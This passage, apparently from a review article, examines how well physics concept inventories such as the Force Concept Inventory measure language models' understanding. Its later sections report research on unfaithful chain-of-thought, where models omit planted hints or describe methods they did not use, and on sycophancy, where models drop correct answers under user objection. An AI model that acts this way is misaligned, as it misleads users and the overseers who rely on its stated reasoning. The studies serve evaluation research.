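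Rewriting a problem can make it easier. *RePro* (2026) tested models on rewritten mathematics problems whose answers had passed a formal check. Small models mostly did worse on the new versions, and Qwen2-1.5B lost 21 points on the easiest level. Some other models improved, often because the new wording was clearer or depended less on a diagram. The size of a drop therefore isn't a direct measure of memorisation.

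A more revealing method is to change a question so that its familiar answer becomes wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) did this with 25 well-known logic puzzles, using 149 variants that were often much easier than the originals. Leading models of late 2024 and early 2025 solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants. They often recognised the type of puzzle, missed the change and gave the standard solution to the original. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with FCI items, though it would be easy to do. For example, the question about a truck colliding with a car could ask which vehicle's velocity changes faster, instead of which exerts the greater force.

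An irrelevant detail can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, gave two small open models sets of four physics problems that differed only in one irrelevant detail, and used algebra software to prove that the correct answer stayed the same. In one set, the task was to find an object's kinetic energy, and the detail that varied was the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B answered all four versions correctly, but the probability it gave to the right answer fell by almost two thirds between the smallest floor area and the largest.

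This probability fell by about 40% or more on half of 140 such sets for Qwen2.5-7B and on 23% of them for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest falls came when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem the answer was a torque of 6.928 newton-metres. When the text also mentioned an unrelated torque of 6.9, the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of more than 20,000. These are small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. But they show that a model can get every version of a question right and still be sensitive to things that a physicist would ignore.

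### Original problems and invented laws

Models often score lower on new, difficult problems than on familiar tests, but novelty is rarely the only difference. In *Physics-R1* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79.7% on a multiple-choice physics test and 33.4% on olympiad problems that had passed a check for contamination. The olympiad problems were also much harder and had no answer options, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the 46-point gap is due to contamination.

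The strongest evidence that newer models can solve original problems comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). For that paper, physicists checked apparent errors by leading models on six tests of advanced physics and found that most were faults in the tests or in the marking. On one test, an automatic marker gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

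Three of the tests consist of original questions written by experts, which models are less likely to have seen. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 79% and 88% on these, compared with 90% to 95% on three tests drawn from public sources. The gap may reflect some contamination, but the expert questions are probably also harder.

Some of the corrections favoured the models. On one of the expert tests, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong every time, then removed the flawed ones. The result for CritPt, a set of research-level problems, is more convincing. The official solutions were unavailable even to Ansari and colleagues, so their experts derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on 56 of these problems in their original wording, and it can hardly have done this by recalling answers.

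Changing the laws of physics tests even more strictly whether a model can apply a principle. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) used everyday language to describe imaginary worlds to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to work out the rules from 10 to 12 observations, restate them precisely, and use them to make predictions. Each model tried each world five times.

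In one world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nothing is pushing it. The models passed six of 15 trials. This understates how well they grasped the law, because Zhang also marked trials as failed when the list of rules was repetitive or poorly organised. GPT-5.5 had the physics right in all five of its trials but passed only two. Without the requirement about organisation, nine of the 15 trials would have passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, and in four of its five trials it drifted back towards ordinary Newtonian physics when it formulated the rules.

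The models also passed six of 15 trials in a world that follows Aristotle's physics, where heavier objects fall faster and motion stops when the push ends. The marking was strict here too. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.7 lost credit for calling objects "denser", because density was a forbidden concept.

The models passed none of the trials in a third world, where every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second. A spring that starts out swinging 10 centimetres swings 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, since 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. The models made 60 numerical predictions about new situations in this world. All 60 had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, usually because the model assumed that energy was shrinking and calculated the other quantities from it with ordinary formulas. These results are rough, because each model had only five trials.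 Still, the models could often work with a law that no textbook contains, and when they made mistakes, they mostly relied on the physics they already knew.

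## Do models choose the wrong answers that attract students?

Models favor the students' common wrong answers to some extent, though the match seems to be weakest on questions with pictures. In one large comparison, open models that got a question wrong chose the students' most common wrong option about half the time, compared with a third expected by chance. But GPT-5.2's errors on the unpublished relative-motion test matched the students' errors only about as often as expected by chance. A model and a student can also choose the same wrong option for quite different reasons.

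### Why the wrong options matter

A good distractor is a wrong answer that a common mistake leads to. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which describes a dataset of students' answers, gives an example. If the question is 1/2 + 1/3, the option 2/5 attracts students who add the numerators and denominators separately. The option 1/5 is also wrong, but it is harder to say what mistake would produce it.

A right answer is weaker evidence of understanding if the test-taker's likely mistakes are not among the options. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a student understands a concept, and that those who understand it get the item right 90% of the time. If the distractors work well, students who don't understand it might be right only 10% of the time. The probability that a student who answers correctly understands the concept is then

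(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

A model that lacks the concept but doesn't share the students' mistakes might rule out two of the five options for some other reason and guess among the rest. It would then be right a third of the time, and the same calculation would give only 0.73.

These numbers are invented, but the FCI's distractors do lead the weakest students to score worse on most items than they would by guessing. Assuming the same of models would be risky.

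### How students' wrong answers go together

Students' wrong answers also form patterns across items. Wells and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of wrong options on the FCI, kept the pairs with correlations above 0.2, and used a program to group the linked options. They repeated this on 1,000 random samples of their data and kept the options that fell into the same group more than 80% of the time. This gave nine groups for answers from before the mechanics course and 11 for answers from after it.

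Some wrong answers go together because of the test's layout. In items 8 and 9, someone kicks a sliding puck sideways. A student who thinks the kick wipes out the earlier motion will choose the wrong path on item 8 and, by the same reasoning, the wrong speed on item 9, losing two points for one mistake.

The other groups mostly match known misconceptions. The table shows how often students still chose the options in some of these groups after the course.

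| Belief | Items | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest force determines the motion | 17, 25 | 42% | 37% |
| The heavier or more active object exerts the larger force | 4, 15, 28 | 32% | 33% |
| Motion requires a force in its direction | 5, 11, 13, 18, 30 | 22% | 20% |
| An object released from a circular path keeps curving | 6, 7 | 14% | 5% |

These beliefs do not seem to form an alternative theory of motion. When Wells and colleagues included weaker correlations, the groups grew larger, but many of the new groups combined items that had little to do with each other. So a student who gets the third law wrong makes predictable errors on a few similar items, but not necessarily on the rest of the test.

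This gives a stricter test of whether a model has a student's misconception. A model that has the misconception should choose the linked wrong options together, so one matching answer is not enough to show it.

### What GPT-3.5 had in common with students

The argument that models make the same kinds of mistakes as students began with GPT-3.5. In *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, Wheeler and Scherr (2023) concluded that its answers were consistent with an accurate understanding of the theory but were often wrong when it applied the theory to a particular situation. Many students have the same difficulty.

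The longer version of the study, which Wheeler and colleagues put online, includes the example of item 9, where GPT-3.5 added the puck's original speed to the speed from the kick. The two motions are at right angles, so speeds of 3 and 4 metres per second would combine to give 5, not 7. Simply adding the speeds is a common mistake among students, and the FCI has an option for it.

Other errors looked less like a student's. On the item about a ball on a string, GPT-3.5 once wrote that the ball's path would curve inwards because the person swinging it was also moving in a circle, an idea few students are likely to believe.

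A model can choose the same wrong answer as students for a different reason, so a teacher who saw only the answer could diagnose the wrong problem. In the rocket item, the engine pushes the rocket sideways with a constant force, and GPT-3.5 wrote that the rocket's speed would stay constant. Students make this mistake too. In the classification that Wells and colleagues used, it reflects the belief that speed is proportional to force, so that a steady push gives a steady speed. GPT-3.5's reason was that the rocket would move in a circle. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that it mistook the question for one about an orbit, where the answer would have been correct.

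GPT-3.5 also lacked one of the students' most persistent misconceptions, which concerns Newton's third law. It got most of the third-law questions right. In Wells and colleagues' sample, about a third of the students still chose the wrong answers linked to this misconception on three of those questions after a university course.

Wheeler and colleagues picked out examples and did not count how often GPT-3.5 chose the wrong answer that students choose most often. Their study is good evidence that some of GPT-3.5's errors resembled students' errors, but it can't show that most did.

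### Counting the matches

In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) counted how often models chose the wrong answers that attract students. They collected 3,202 four-option questions, about a fifth of them in physics, with records of how students had answered. They tested open models from the Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

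When a model answered incorrectly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. The rate was slightly higher for larger models. Qwen's smallest model chose the students' most common wrong answer in 52% of its 1,781 errors, and its largest did so in 59% of its 435 errors.

Students who get a question wrong don't always choose the most common wrong answer either. In an example that Liu and colleagues use to explain their method, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third, so 46% of the students who get the question wrong (30 out of 65) choose the most common wrong option. A model that matches 59% of the time would choose it more often than the students in this example do.

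However, the match fell to between 39% and 44% when Liu and colleagues scored each option's text separately, so that the model never saw the options side by side. Some of the agreement may therefore come from how the options look next to each other. Flawed questions could also inflate the agreement, because good students and good models will tend to choose the same "wrong" answer if the answer key is wrong or a second option is defensible. This matters most for the best models, because they make few other errors.

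Liu and colleagues also compared the probability that a model gave to each wrong option with the share of students who chose it. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.37. The models tended to give higher probabilities to the wrong options that more students chose, but a test developer could not use these probabilities to predict reliably which wrong options will attract a class.

### Better models, pictures or a different method?

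Later studies of physics inventories found much less similarity between models' and students' wrong answers. In the relative-motion study by Tufino and colleagues, GPT-5.2's wrong answers had little in common with the students'. Kortemeyer and colleagues did not check whether the wrong answers that GPT-4o kept repeating were also the ones students chose most often. But they warn that GPT-4o doesn't necessarily have the strengths and difficulties of a good student, even when it outscores the average student.

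Between the early studies and these, the models improved and researchers began to show them the drawings. Tufino and colleagues counted matching answers instead of discussing examples, as Wheeler and colleagues had.

The drawings are probably the most important difference. Most of GPT-5.2's errors came from misreading pictures that people find easy to read. Test developers have no reason to write a wrong answer for someone who mistakes a straight path for a curved one, so which wrong answer such an error leads to is largely accidental. Liu and colleagues used text questions, and the match with students was well above chance.

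Improvement in the models is a weaker explanation. In Liu and colleagues' results, the larger and more accurate models made errors that were, if anything, slightly more like students' errors. But those models were from 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 may behave differently. This is hard to test because they make so few mistakes on basic text questions. GPT-4o already answered every FCI item without a picture correctly in English, which leaves no wrong answers to compare.

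The answer also depends on the method. West counted how often GPT-3.5, in the role of a high-school student, picked the popular wrong answers, and it did so only slightly more often than random guessing would. This count makes it look much less like a student than Wheeler and colleagues' examples do.

The best way to separate these explanations would be to give old and new models the same items, once as text and once with drawings, and count how often each model's wrong answers match the students'. The items would have to be hard enough that even the newest models get some wrong.

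### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

Even if models made different errors from students, they might still find the same questions difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* with 21 models and four sets of exam questions that had data on their difficulty for people. They treated the models as a class of students and estimated each question's difficulty for the group, using a simpler form of item response theory than Wang and Bao's. They then calculated the correlation between the rankings of the questions by difficulty for models and for people, where 1 would mean that the rankings are identical.

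| Exam | Questions | Correlation between difficulty for models and for people | Share of the hardest third for people that at least 90% of models got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32% |

The correlations are positive but weak. The lowest is partly a ceiling effect. On 76% of the medical questions, at least 90% of the models were right, so most questions differed little in how hard they were for models. Even so, a question's difficulty for medical students is a very weak predictor of whether a model will get it right.

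Many questions were hard for people and easy for models, but few were the reverse. Of the third that people found easiest, no more than 1.3% were questions that most models got wrong. The pattern is quite different on physics inventories with pictures. For example, most students correctly answered the item about a drone seen from a boat, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning off always got it wrong. This also suggests that pictures cause much of the difference, although the comparison is loose because Li and colleagues counted questions that most of their 21 models failed, and so would have missed failures peculiar to a single model.

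Polverini and colleagues found a similar contrast on the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment, where nearly all the items have pictures. GPT-4o scored at least 80% on 14 of the 31 items and 20% or less on six, while the students' success rates were spread fairly evenly between 16% and 83%. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because one model can easily give the same answer every time, but an average over thousands of students will rarely be close to 0% or 100%.

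Models are also poor at judging what people find difficult. When Li and colleagues showed the models each question with its correct answer and asked how hard it was, their ratings correlated with the real difficulty at 0.28 on average. GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. A smaller language model of an older type predicted their difficulty better.

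### Asking a model to play a student

If a model doesn't make students' mistakes unprompted, a researcher can ask it to. This would help test developers, who need hundreds of students to try out a new inventory. Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023) tried it with GPT-4 in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, using a version of the FCI in which they had replaced the drawings with written descriptions.

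They first gave GPT-4 general roles, which made no real difference. It averaged 24.9 right answers out of 30 without a role, and 24.3 both as a tenth-grade student and as an engineering student. Li and colleagues later found the same with newer models. When they told GPT-5 to answer as a weak student, its score on the SAT mathematics questions fell only from 92.4% to 91.4%. Some models scored slightly higher as weak students.

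Kieser and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to answer from the perspective of someone with a particular misconception, which they named or described in the prompt. The scores now varied about as widely as those of real students. But scores can vary this widely without coming from the same errors that students make, and the results for individual misconceptions look unrealistic.

For example, when GPT-4 played someone who believes that the stronger object exerts the larger force, it got almost every item wrong. That belief concerns Newton's third law, which only four of the 30 items directly test. A real student with the misconception would miss those four but could do well on much of the rest, since Wells and colleagues found that students' misconceptions are largely separate. GPT-4 seems to have played someone who is wrong about physics in general. But when it played someone who believes in an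 outward "centrifugal" force on circling objects, its score didn't fall.

The study's real students are also a doubtful standard for comparison. Kieser and colleagues report that 121 German engineering students averaged 14% on the FCI at the start of their course, which is below the 20% expected from guessing and far below the pre-instruction averages in Wells and colleagues' sample (43% for men and 32% for women). A scoring error seems more likely than a class that weak.

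### Imitating a misconception and having one

Kieser and colleagues also print two of GPT-4's explanations for the broken-string item. In one, it wrote that a person who believes in centrifugal force might choose the path that first goes outwards. It then said the correct answer was the straight line along the tangent and explained why. In the other, it did the same for someone who believes that a moving object carries a force with it.

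In imitating a student, GPT-4 described a misconception as a physics teacher could. A student who has the misconception believes that the wrong path is the right one and, as Halloun and Hestenes saw in their interviews, does not give up that belief easily. The student also makes the mistake without being asked to, whereas GPT-4 made it because of an instruction and could have given the correct answer.

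GPT-4 may not have needed to work out what such a student would think. The 1992 list of misconceptions gives the FCI options that match each one, and physics teachers have written about these mistakes for decades. A model that has learned from this literature could match the name of a misconception to the corresponding wrong answer.

A model that imitates a student's wrong answer shows that it knows about the misconception, but the imitation is little evidence of the mistakes the model would make by itself. A failed imitation also doesn't show that the model lacks this knowledge. GPT-4 failed to act like a tenth-grader, but with a more specific prompt it showed some knowledge of what tenth-graders get wrong.

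A simulated class could still help to rank questions by difficulty, even if none of its members resembles a real student. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports that simulated students gave better estimates of the difficulty of school mathematics problems than a model did when asked directly. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave estimates that had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.15 with real students' results. Li and colleagues found that averaging GPT-5's difficulty ratings over several student roles raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. They think this happened because averaging removes some of the noise, not because GPT-5 became better at playing a student.

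### A list made from models' own mistakes

An alternative is to start from the mistakes that models make. Kortemeyer and colleagues suggest developing assessments specifically for the AI systems used in education, but don't say what these would look like. Siddiq and colleagues took a step toward this in software security. They gave five models multiple-choice questions, pieces of vulnerable code, course assignments, real-world cases and design projects, looked for recurring errors, and compiled a list of 51 misconceptions.

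The method resembles the early work on the FCI, when Halloun and Hestenes collected students' wrong answers before writing any distractors. Both approaches can find errors that no teacher would have thought of. The range of tasks also helped, because the models did well at recalling, explaining and applying what they knew, but much worse at evaluating or designing a system. A test made only of simple questions would have missed many of their problems.

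To turn the list into a test, someone would still have to write questions that offer these misconceptions as wrong answers, then check that a model that makes an error in one setting also makes it in others. Without that check, a recurring error could come from the wording of one type of task.

An inventory for models might also go out of date quickly, because it would probably need new distractors whenever the models' typical errors changed. The FCI's distractors still attracted students in Wells and colleagues' study, more than 25 years after the test appeared, because each new class arrives with much the same ideas about motion. Models change much faster. Google's Gemini Pro went from usually failing one relative-motion item to always solving it in the next version.

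## Does a right answer come with right reasoning?

A right answer usually comes with right reasoning, judging by what the models write. When Aldazharova and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations for 1,200 answers to the FCI, they found only one right answer with wrong reasoning, but a great many wrong answers with right reasoning. By that count, the score understated GPT-4's knowledge of physics. Researchers with stricter criteria have found more right answers with flawed explanations. There is also good evidence that a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer.

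### GPT-4's 1,200 answers

Aldazharova and colleagues gave GPT-4 a screenshot of each of the 30 items in 40 separate conversations and asked for an answer with a brief explanation. GPT-4 got 686 of the 1,200 answers right (57%). It was right every time on eleven items and wrong every time on items 6, 7, 12 and 14, which all have drawings.

False negatives, or wrong answers with correct reasoning, appeared on 14 of the 30 items. The clearest case is item 7, about a ball whose string breaks. In all 40 trials, GPT-4 correctly explained that the ball would continue in a straight line along the tangent, but then chose path C instead of path B, which is the tangent in the drawing. A teacher who saw only the letter might conclude that GPT-4 didn't know Newton's first law.

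The paper gives no total for the false negatives, but its counts for individual items imply between 217 and 325 among the 514 wrong answers. Counting those answers as right would raise GPT-4's score from 57% to between 75% and 84%. The range is wide because the paper gives the counts for seven items only as between 8 and 30.

Some of these judgements also look generous. On item 21, GPT-4 wrote first that a rocket's sideways thrust points to the right, and then that it points upwards. Aldazharova and colleagues counted this reasoning as correct because GPT-4 concluded that the path would curve. They don't report whether a second person judged the explanations independently.

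A false negative can come from a misread drawing, but it can also happen when a model answers before it reasons. Item 9 asks for the speed of a puck after a sideways kick. In one trial, GPT-4 first chose the option that adds the two speeds together. It then used the Pythagorean theorem, which is the right method, and explained why simple addition is wrong.

### Stating a rule and using it

Stating the right principle doesn't always show that a model understands the physics. Polverini and colleagues examined how GPT-4o used the right-hand rule for magnetic forces on four items of the electricity and magnetism test. When the model stated the rule, it was correct 95% of the time, but it then misapplied the correct rule in 70% of cases. Some replies described anatomically impossible hand positions.

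Applying the rule is part of what the test measures, so it would be too generous to call these wrong answers false negatives. The broken-string item is different, because someone who knows that the ball follows the tangent only has to find the tangent in the drawing.

### Real errors about force and motion

GPT-4 also made errors that had little to do with drawings. In item 26, a woman who has been pushing a box across a floor at constant speed doubles her push. If the original push was F, friction must also have been F, because the forces balanced. The net force is now

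2F − F = F

so the box keeps speeding up. GPT-4 got this right in only 11 of 40 trials. In one reply, it argued that friction might increase with the box's speed until the forces balanced again, which would give a new constant speed. In the standard textbook treatment, friction on a sliding box doesn't depend on its speed.

Item 29 is about the forces on an office chair at rest and has no picture. GPT-4 chose the same wrong option in 33 of 40 trials. In the reply that Aldazharova and colleagues quote, it wrote that the air exerts a net downward force on the chair. On item 11, it wrote five times that a frictionless surface can't push up on a puck.

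Some of GPT-4's errors resemble the students' belief that a moving object carries a force along with it, which physics teachers call impetus. On item 5, about a ball in a frictionless channel, GPT-4 described the ball's inertia as a force in the direction of motion. On item 30, it wrote that the force of a tennis player's hit still acts on the ball in flight. GPT-4 also answered both items incorrectly, so its score correctly reflected these errors.

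Aldazharova and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 retains the impetus theory. Their own results make this doubtful. Wells and colleagues found that students' wrong answers based on this belief tend to go together on five items. GPT-4 was right on those items at very different rates:

| Item | Right answers out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 18 |
| 11 | 14 |
| 13 | 40 |
| 18 | 40 |
| 30 | 5 |

A student who believed in impetus would probably miss items 13 and 18 too. GPT-4 wrote sentences that such a student might write, but it didn't apply the belief consistently.

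### How many right answers are false positives?

Aldazharova and colleagues found only one false positive, a correct answer with faulty reasoning, on item 26. In that item, a box is moving at constant speed when the push on it is doubled. GPT-4 correctly answered that the box's speed would keep increasing, but it ignored friction and wrote that doubling the push would double the acceleration. The box's acceleration was zero before the push doubled, so doubling that acceleration would have left the speed constant.

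One false positive among 686 right answers is a very low rate. Yasuda and colleagues found rates of more than 50% on items 6, 7 and 16 among students with middling scores. GPT-4 never got items 6 and 7 right, so it could not produce a false positive on them. Item 16 allows a better comparison. Some students attribute the equal forces in that item to the vehicles' constant speed. GPT-4 got it right all 40 times. In the reply that the paper quotes, it wrote that the forces are equal whether or not the vehicles are accelerating, so it did not make the students' mistake, at least in that reply.

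Lenient marking could also explain part of the low rate, because coders who overlook errors in explanations will find too few false positives and too many false negatives. The table shows how much the results vary with the model and the criterion.

| Model and items | What counted as a flaw | Right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 23 FCI items, marked by West | A false statement in the explanation | 5 of 15 |
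| GPT-4, 30 FCI items, marked by Aldazharova and colleagues | Incorrect reasoning | 1 of 686 |
| GPT-5.2, 21 relative-motion items, marked by Tufino and colleagues | Cases they single out as false positives | 3 of 462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, relative-motion item 15 | A misread drawing | 23 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, relative-motion item 15 | A misread drawing | 25 of 30 |

The last three rows come from the same study. Tufino and colleagues define a false positive as a right answer given despite a misread picture or incorrect reasoning. By that definition, the two Gemini models produced 48 false positives on item 15 alone, but the paper doesn't list them as false positives. Tufino and colleagues explain that the models misread one of the wrong options, which didn't affect their choice of the right one.

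That is a sensible reason not to worry much about those 48 answers. A flaw matters more if the right answer depended on it, as when GPT-5.2 misread the options on item 16 and chose the correct one by mistake. Two of the three cases the paper singles out are milder. On item 2, GPT-5.2 first misdescribed the diagram, then described it correctly before choosing its answer.

Yasuda and colleagues' subquestions test the ideas behind an item one at a time. A researcher could put them to a model in separate conversations, which would avoid some of the judgements about whether an untidy explanation is good enough.

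### Does the explanation show how the model got the answer?

The evidence so far comes from what the models wrote. A correct explanation shows that a model can produce a correct argument, but the model may have reached its answer another way.

A model writes from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the answer letter can't have helped to choose it. Most of the replies that Aldazharova and colleagues quote start with the letter. Tufino and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the answer last. But the Gemini models had their separate reasoning mode on, so they may have reached an answer before writing the explanation that the researchers marked.

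The step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, usually called "chain of thought", can be misleading too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this. In one experiment it describes, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the model's internal activity found that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with a more exact calculation. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described a valid method that it hadn't used, the one taught in school, of adding the digits and carrying the one.

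Models can also make a mistake in their written steps and still reach the right answer. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. A strict grader would call this a false positive, although the model evidently had access to the right value.

Other experiments plant a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and look at the cases where the hint changes the model's choice. A full account of the model's reasoning would include the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

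In a newer study, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the private reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A researcher who reads only the final answer could therefore miss a cause that the model had mentioned in its reasoning.

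These rates are rough, since Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. They also can't be applied directly to the FCI, because concept inventories don't normally contain planted hints. But they show that a model's plausible explanation can leave out what led it to its answer. On a famous test, the omitted factor could be a memorised answer or a familiar type of question.

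### Easy questions and settled answers

Written reasoning seems to be less informative on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early a model settles on its final answer. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict that answer from the model's internal activity. They also interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer at once, and had another model read the text so far and judge whether it pointed to an answer.

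They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. Stopping the reasoning when the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the reasoning went on, so the reasoning seems to have helped produce the answer. The contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker for GPT-OSS.

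Boppana and colleagues didn't use a concept inventory, but for a strong model, the item about the truck and the car is probably more like an easy recall question than a graduate-level problem. If so, the model may have settled on "equal forces" before writing anything about Newton's third law. Its explanation would then be weaker evidence that it had worked the answer out. The explanation could still be correct, as it can be when people recognise an answer first and justify it afterwards.

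Physics researchers differ on what a model's written reasoning shows. Polverini and colleagues call the written steps "a window into the models' problem-solving process". Tufino and colleagues are more careful. They say they classified the models' text, not their internal processes, so a "visual error" in their study means a wrong description of the picture. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning rely on it as an account of how the model works, for example to diagnose its errors. The figure is approximate because GPT-4o sorted the papers.

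### Testing an explanation by changing the question

A better test is whether an explanation predicts what the model does when the question changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs this test automatically. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 replies. The system's explanation was that the function's input names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 replies.

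Karvonen and colleagues also found cases where nobody had planted a hint and a model's written reasoning still did not reflect what caused its behaviour. They warn that their own system's explanations are often incomplete, so they rely on the measured effect of each change.

Some of the physics evidence already has this form. When Polverini and Gregorcic replaced the lift graph with a description, GPT-4 succeeded. This result supports their view that GPT-4 had misread the graph, and it is much stronger evidence than the written replies alone.

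Related items on the FCI can also help test whether right answers come from right reasoning. If GPT-4 used Newton's third law for the collision between the truck and the car, it should also be right when a car pushes a truck, both while they speed up and at constant speed. Aldazharova and colleagues found that it was right 40 times out of 40 on each of these three items, and 36 times out of 40 on a fourth, in which one student pushes another. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could apply the law across these situations, though they are all familiar textbook cases.

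### What happens when a user disagrees

Another way to test an answer is to challenge it. Dunlap and colleagues did this with the 17 combinations of OpenAI model and reasoning effort that they had tested on the modified broken-string item. They also used a question about a basketball released at the top of a ramp 1 metre high. Its speed v at the bottom is

v = √(2gh / (1 + k))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the height, and k depends on how the ball's mass is distributed. A hollow ball has a k of 2/3, which gives 3.4 metres per second, the best answer for a basketball. Treating it as solid gives 3.7, and assuming that it slides without rolling gives 4.4.

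The models did not defend answers attributed to them. Dunlap and colleagues put an invented answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user object, argue for another option and ask whether the model agreed. They tried every pair of different options ten times, which produced 1,020 replies for the ramp item and 3,400 for the string item. The table shows some of the string results.

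| Model and reasoning effort | Right when first asked | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Accepted a wrong correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high | 77.5% | 8% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-5, medium | 80% | 23% | 90% | 21% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 37.5% | 8% | 15% | 4% |
| o3 | 45% | 38% | 80% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 73% | 83% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini, high | 12.5% | 80% | 93% | 80% |
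| GPT-5-nano, high | 32.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5 at high effort usually kept a right answer and always accepted a right correction. GPT-5-nano agreed with the user every time. At minimal effort, GPT-5 kept right answers just as often as at high effort but rejected most right corrections. Because it mostly kept whatever answer it had supposedly given, keeping a right one is weak evidence that it knew the answer.

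To separate agreement with the user from a preference for one option, Dunlap and colleagues defined a sycophancy index. For options x and y, it takes the smaller of two rates:

sycophancy for a pair = min(share of switches from x to y, share of switches from y to x)

The index for a question is the average score over all pairs of answers. On the ramp question, GPT-4.1 always switched between the hollow-ball and solid-ball answers when the user argued for the other one, so that pair scores 1. It always switched from the sliding answer to the hollow-ball answer but made the reverse switch only 30% of the time, so that pair scores 0.3. It never switched from the solid-ball answer to the sliding answer, so that pair scores 0, and the index for the question is 0.43.

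At high effort, GPT-5-nano gave up a right answer in 5% of trials on the ramp question but in 100% on the string question. The string question's drawing probably explains the difference. The invented answers to that question all said that the ball would follow the tangent, and they differed only in which arrow they called the tangent. A model that can't tell the arrows apart has no good reason to prefer its supposed earlier answer to the user's, so it may switch to a wrong letter while still accepting Newton's first law.

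The user's argument on the ramp question was about physics, so giving in to it is stronger evidence that a model understands the physics poorly. GPT-4.1-nano abandoned the best answer in 95% of trials. But a model might know the physics and still give in because it learned in training to agree with users. Keeping the right answer also doesn't show that a model could have found it on its own. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini never gave the hollow-ball answer when first asked, but never abandoned that answer once it was in the conversation.

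People are not a simple standard for comparison with a language model. The students Halloun and Hestenes interviewed held firmly to their misconceptions, while the graduate students who had Newton's third law wrong improved by changing their minds.

Dunlap and colleagues present their work mainly as a method. They used two questions and one wording of the objection, and did not test the differences for statistical significance. A more direct test of the physics in the string question would have a user argue that the ball keeps curving because it was moving in a circle before the string broke.

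## Can a model pass the test without having the concept?

In principle, it can. The questions on a good concept inventory rule out the misunderstandings that people have, but a language model could misunderstand the concept in some other way that the questions don't test for. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues set out this argument formally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They also found that models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed to use concepts they could define correctly. None of those concepts came from physics, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with the leading models of 2026.

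Newer evidence suggests that some questions that are hard for people are easy for models, and vice versa, so a model and a student with the same score can have quite different abilities.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

A teacher can't check a student's understanding of a concept in every possible case, but asking a few questions works because people get concepts wrong in a small number of regular ways. Mancoridis and colleagues use the example of a haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a single poem reveals it.

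The formal version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Let X be the set of all statements and examples relevant to a concept. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each member of X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't.
2. One interpretation, f*, is correct.
3. People's interpretations all belong to a limited set, F_h. It contains f* and the misunderstandings that people really have.
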